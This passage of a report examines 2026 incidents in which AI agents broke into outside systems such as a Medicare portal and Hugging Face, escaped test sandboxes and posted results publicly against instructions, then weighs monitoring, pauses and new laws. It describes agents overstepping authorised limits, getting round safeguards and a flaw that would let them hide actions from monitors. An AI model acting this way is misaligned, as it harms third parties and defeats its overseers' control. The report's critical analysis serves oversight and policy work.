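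Other developers found incidents too. Anadolu Agency reported in July that Anthropic's models had breached three organisations during badly configured tests, and Muncaster's *Anthropic Reveals Yet Another Cybersecurity Incident* (2026) reported a fourth case in September. eWeek's *OpenAI Slows AI Development After Hugging Face Breach* (2026) mentioned similar episodes with Meta's models. *This team accidentally let AIs loose to attack companies* (Centers, 2026), published by the conservative outlet Blaze Media, reported that the contractor Irregular had connected some of its test networks to the real internet while testing models for Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta.

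| Incident | Happened | Developer noticed | Disclosed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's models breach three organisations | From April | July | 30 July |
| OpenAI's internal model gets round restrictions | By June | During use | 20 July |
| OpenAI's agent enters the Medicare portal | 18 June | By 12 August | 10 September, to the government |
| OpenAI's agents break into Hugging Face | 11–13 July | 20 July | 16 July by Hugging Face, 21 July by OpenAI |
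| Meta's models in similar episodes | By August | After the Hugging Face breach | By 19 August |
| OpenAI's research model gains internet access | 20 September | 20 September | By 25 September |

Hugging Face announced the break-in before OpenAI knew that its own agents were responsible. The victim in the Medicare case did not notice the breach, so it went undiscovered until OpenAI looked for it almost eight weeks later.

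OpenAI handled the September incident much better. It paused training the same day, after spending the summer improving its monitoring. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) describes the new system. OpenAI aims to raise an alert within 30 minutes of a sign of trouble. If the alert suggests a serious violation, staff should pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. The monitoring adds about 20% to the cost of the computing it covers.

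Serious incidents are hard to pick out because they are rare. OpenAI's review covered billions of runs, and the company has told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents. Suppose that two billion runs include 200 serious incidents, or one in ten million. A monitor that wrongly flags one harmless run in 10,000 would raise about 200,000 false alarms, or 1,000 for each real incident. OpenAI therefore has automated systems investigate first, so its staff depend on those systems to pass on the right cases. At the assumed incident rate, a test of 10,000 runs before release would have about a 1 in 1,000 chance of including a serious incident.

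Slow disclosure is common. IT Brew's *What does good rogue agent disclosure etiquette look like?* (2026) reports that Manifold listed 59 public incidents between July 2025 and September 2026 in which agents did harm their operators had not intended. The median time from the agent's first action to disclosure was 70 days. Companies fully explained the cause in only 24% of cases and named the exact model and version in 12%, which makes it hard for others to learn from the incidents. Manifold, which sells AI security, could count only incidents that became public, so disclosure overall may be worse.

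### Telling the victims

OpenAI told the Australian government about the Medicare breach four weeks after discovering it. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) traces the delay through documents a minister released to parliament. OpenAI's security team had recorded the incident by 12 August. On 1 September, Sam Altman met Australia's deputy prime minister and did not mention the breach, according to Antena 3's *Culmea ironiei*, which relays reporting by Guardian Australia.

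On 10 September OpenAI finally emailed the public inbox for security tips at Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare. Staff checked the inbox once a day, saw the message the following afternoon and confirmed the flaw on 15 September. The government was also slow, though much less so than OpenAI, as the news reached the prime minister's office and the national cybersecurity coordinator nine days after the email.

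OpenAI said it had spent the time since August verifying the facts and identifying the information involved, according to etnet's *澳洲總理：OpenAI智能體侵入政府網站，三個月後OpenAI才告知* (2026). It found no sign that the agent had reached patient records. In October, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, told a parliamentary hearing that the company should have informed those affected much sooner.

Checking the facts is a fair reason for some delay, but OpenAI could have sent a warning first and the details later. Criminals could have used the flaw in the government's server while the company investigated. Nothing required OpenAI to report quickly. Computertrends' *Austrálie zpřísňuje dohled nad umělou inteligencí po průniku agenta OpenAI* notes that companies decide for themselves whether to disclose such incidents, and that OpenAI and Anthropic both told the Australian parliament they would welcome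 a law requiring disclosure.

### Harm before release

Correction after public release could not have prevented the Medicare breach. Users had noticed ChatGPT's flattery within days, but no customer was using the agent involved in the breach, so regulators had no product to recall. The agent also lacked the usual safeguards of OpenAI's public models. The people exposed to the harm had no dealings with OpenAI, and only OpenAI had records of what the agent had done.

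Withdrawing a model does not always undo what it did while in use inside the company. OpenAI's long-running model was supposed to share the results of one experiment only with colleagues, but it posted them on a public website. OpenAI quickly took the post down, but others had already seen the method, and six later record-breaking entries in a public contest cited it. The leak was harmless, but OpenAI could not have reversed a dangerous one.

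OpenAI drew a more hopeful lesson from that model, writing that the experience had "reinforced the value of iterative deployment" because no fixed set of tests can reveal everything a model will do. On this view, internal use is the first and smallest release. The argument is partly right, since tests of ordinary size will usually miss a failure that happens once in ten million runs. But it depends on the assumption that having few users puts few people at risk, which is untrue of an agent that can reach the internet.

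Critics also object that OpenAI judged its own repairs. Before restoring access to the model, the company replayed a small set of situations in which the model had misbehaved, this time with new safeguards. It reported that the safeguards caught "considerably more" of the bad actions and that those they missed were all of low severity. One of the missed actions was a command that would have stopped every program the model was allowed to stop. It failed only because it ran out of time.

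OpenAI did not publish the number of cases or the share that the safeguards caught. If there were 30 serious cases and the safeguards caught them all, they could still miss up to about 10% of such cases in future (1 − 0.05^(1/30), by the method used for the nuclear record). The engineers had also studied these failures when they designed the safeguards, so the test provides little evidence about new kinds of failure.

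OpenAI added that it had observed no serious circumvention of its safeguards in the weeks since restoring access. How reassuring this is depends on how well the company can detect circumvention. When it published the statement, it had not noticed the Medicare breach of a month earlier, though a different internal agent may have been responsible for that breach.

In October, the AI safety organisations METR and Redwood Research reported the results of an outside review, which found several new weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems, including one that agents could have used to hide hundreds of actions from the monitors. OpenAI told them it had repaired every weakness that affected its production safeguards, but they had not verified this, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). OpenAI deserves some credit for letting them look,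 but their findings support the critics, because the company's own checks had missed these weaknesses.

### Pauses and a shelved product

OpenAI also slowed its own development. On 18 August it announced that it had paused reinforcement learning, a kind of training by trial and error, for two weeks on the latest models it planned to release. It kept its largest planned training run on hold until 28 August. The company had concluded that an upcoming model, Astra, might reach the level of hacking ability defined as "critical" in its safety policy. Many of Astra's tests and training jobs had to wait until engineers moved them to more secure systems.

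The August pause did not prevent another escape. After the research model reached the internet on 20 September, OpenAI stopped training its most capable models, its second such pause in three months, according to KQED's *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites*. OpenAI then had teams of AI agents try to break out of its research systems. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* reports that the agents found previously unknown flaws, escaped from their enclosures, moved between systems and reached the internet. OpenAI says they found no easy way to do this while hiding from its monitors. The company fixed the flaws and resumed training on 1 October.

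The exercise also helped people outside the company. The agents found that attackers could exploit a flaw in Brotli, a widely used data compression tool. Brotli's maintainers had corrected the flaw in February without realising it was dangerous, and had not released a new version. As with Slammer, a repair existed long before it reached most users. OpenAI's warning led the maintainers to release the corrected version.

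OpenAI did not announce until 23 October that training had resumed, so outsiders could not examine the repairs before it restarted. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the safety organisation Apollo Research, said it is always hard to tell from outside whether a developer is sincere about pausing. Adam Gleave of FAR.AI, another safety organisation, thought the August measures were probably enough for the current generation of agents if OpenAI carried them out well, but did not know whether they would be enough for more capable agents.

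OpenAI's decision to hold back a product is more persuasive than the pauses. In September Reuters relayed a Wall Street Journal report that OpenAI had shelved the public release of GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October. In internal tests the model had not reliably stayed within its authorised limits. This is the kind of evidence Zvi Mowshowitz had asked for, since OpenAI gave up revenue and acted before customers came to harm. But the company had been less cautious with the previous version, GPT-6 Astra, which it rated as critical on 1 September and began releasing two days later, with its full hacking abilities reserved for a small group of testers.

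Anthropic's conduct also differed from its promises. In February it dropped a pledge to pause development whenever its safeguards were inadequate. Semafor reported that under the new policy Anthropic would not pause if it lacked a significant lead over its competitors. In August, after its own incidents, Anthropic stopped outside tests of its models' hacking abilities and paused some of its riskier training for several weeks. A company can evidently pause without a pledge to do so, but it can also resume whenever it likes.

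Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for a wider slowdown on 12 September in an essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*. He proposed placing independent evaluators inside AI companies, coordinating the pace of progress across the industry, and cooperating internationally. Anthropic committed to the first step, and Altman said OpenAI would match it. More than 1,100 employees of OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google had already signed a letter asking companies and governments to pace development together.

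### The case against slowing down

President Trump has resisted measures that could hinder AI companies because he considers the industry vital to competition with other countries and to the American stock market, according to WPXI's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI's worst harms*. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, suggested in September that an industry-wide slowdown was unnecessary, and pointed out that Meta had delayed a model over safety and security concerns. His example supports letting each company decide whether to delay a model, if each has good information and is willing to lose sales.

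Competition makes it harder for a company to slow down or pause alone. Hobbhahn said that a company that slows down voluntarily weakens its competitive position. Nick Moës of The Future Society, an AI policy group, thought OpenAI risked being "replaced by Anthropic" if it paused alone, and concluded that a pause has to cover the whole industry. Opponents can reply that a pause covering only American companies would put the United States at the same disadvantage against other countries.

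A slowdown might also deprive defenders of useful tools. In October Australian officials took several government websites offline for urgent repairs after researchers used AI to find flaws in a popular programming language. The country's cybersecurity minister, Tony Burke, wants the government to use AI to find such flaws before attackers do, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach*. This is a good reason to give defenders access to existing models, but a weaker one to train new models without a pause, since OpenAI's agents found the danger in Brotli while training was suspended.

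People who worry about AI disagree about how much a pause achieves. Brianna Rosen of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy said that "pacing buys time, not safety". OpenAI's 11-day pause in September had some value, because the company used it to find and repair flaws. It is harder to say whether the pause was long enough, because OpenAI had not published a standard that its systems had to meet before training could resume.

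### Binding rules

Few of these responses were compulsory. The White House accord, which Trump and the heads of six technology companies signed on 29 September, asks the companies to use internal and external auditors, but it cannot be enforced in court. The administration has since set a deadline of 31 December for developers to hire the external auditors, according to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026). Companies that want good relations with the president may well comply, but a later president could lose interest in the accord.

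The European Union has stronger powers. Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has been able to fine providers of general-purpose AI models up to 3% of their worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Providers of the most capable models must assess and reduce serious risks and report serious incidents. But the EU's AI Act exempts research and testing before a model goes on the market, and several of the 2026 incidents happened at that stage.

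American states have acted before Congress. Since January 2026, California has required large developers to publish safety plans and report critical incidents, according to Tam's *United States*, a summary for the law firm Baker McKenzie. The plans must cover risks from the developer's own use of its models, so the law applies at an earlier stage than the European one. But it defines critical incidents mainly by death, injury or an increased risk of catastrophe, so a breach like the one at Medicare might not qualify. New York's law takes effect in January 2027, and Illinois will require yearly independent audits from 2028. A second California law, also in force since January 2026, requires companion chatbot companies to have a procedure for users who express suicidal thoughts.

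Australia responded most directly. On 10 November, less than five months after the breach, Prime Minister Anthony Albanese announced plans for an AI safety regulator that could fine companies. ABC News' *Australia to launch AI safety regulator after OpenAI's breach* (2026) reports that developers would have to maintain security at every stage of development and quickly tell the government when a model acts against their intentions. An official review also suggested making it a crime to fail to take reasonable steps to prevent harmful conduct by an AI model. The police have not opened a criminal investigation of OpenAI, and it is unclear whether the company broke any existing law. The government plans to introduce the legislation in 2027.

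In the United States, some members of Congress have proposed laws that would not cover the incidents that prompted them. Two representatives introduced the AI Kill Switch Act two days after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face breach. The bill would let the Department of Homeland Security order a company to slow or shut down a dangerous AI system. But according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026), it covers only systems that companies offer to others and excludes incidents during structured testing. The Hugging Face breach began in such a test and involved an unreleased model.

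The draft SAFE AI Act would place government evaluators inside AI companies to test models before the companies use them internally. It would also make developers liable for unintended actions their models take against third parties and let officials limit how fast a company's models improve.

| Rule | Status in early December 2026 | Does it cover models before public release? |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | In force, with fines since August | Mostly no |
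| California's law on advanced AI | In force since January | Partly |
| AI Kill Switch Act | Bill before Congress | No |
| SAFE AI Act | Draft bill | Yes |
| Australian standards | Legislation planned for 2027 | Yes |

Democrats won both houses of Congress in November and have promised to investigate how AI companies disclose incidents, but Trump can veto their bills. *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026), a forecast by the law firm Crowell & Moring, describes the scope and timing of any new law as uncertain. The SAFE AI Act would give the commerce secretary emergency powers almost immediately, but most of its other measures would take effect after 18 months. If it became law in January 2027, those measures would start in July 2028, two years after the break-in at Hugging Face.
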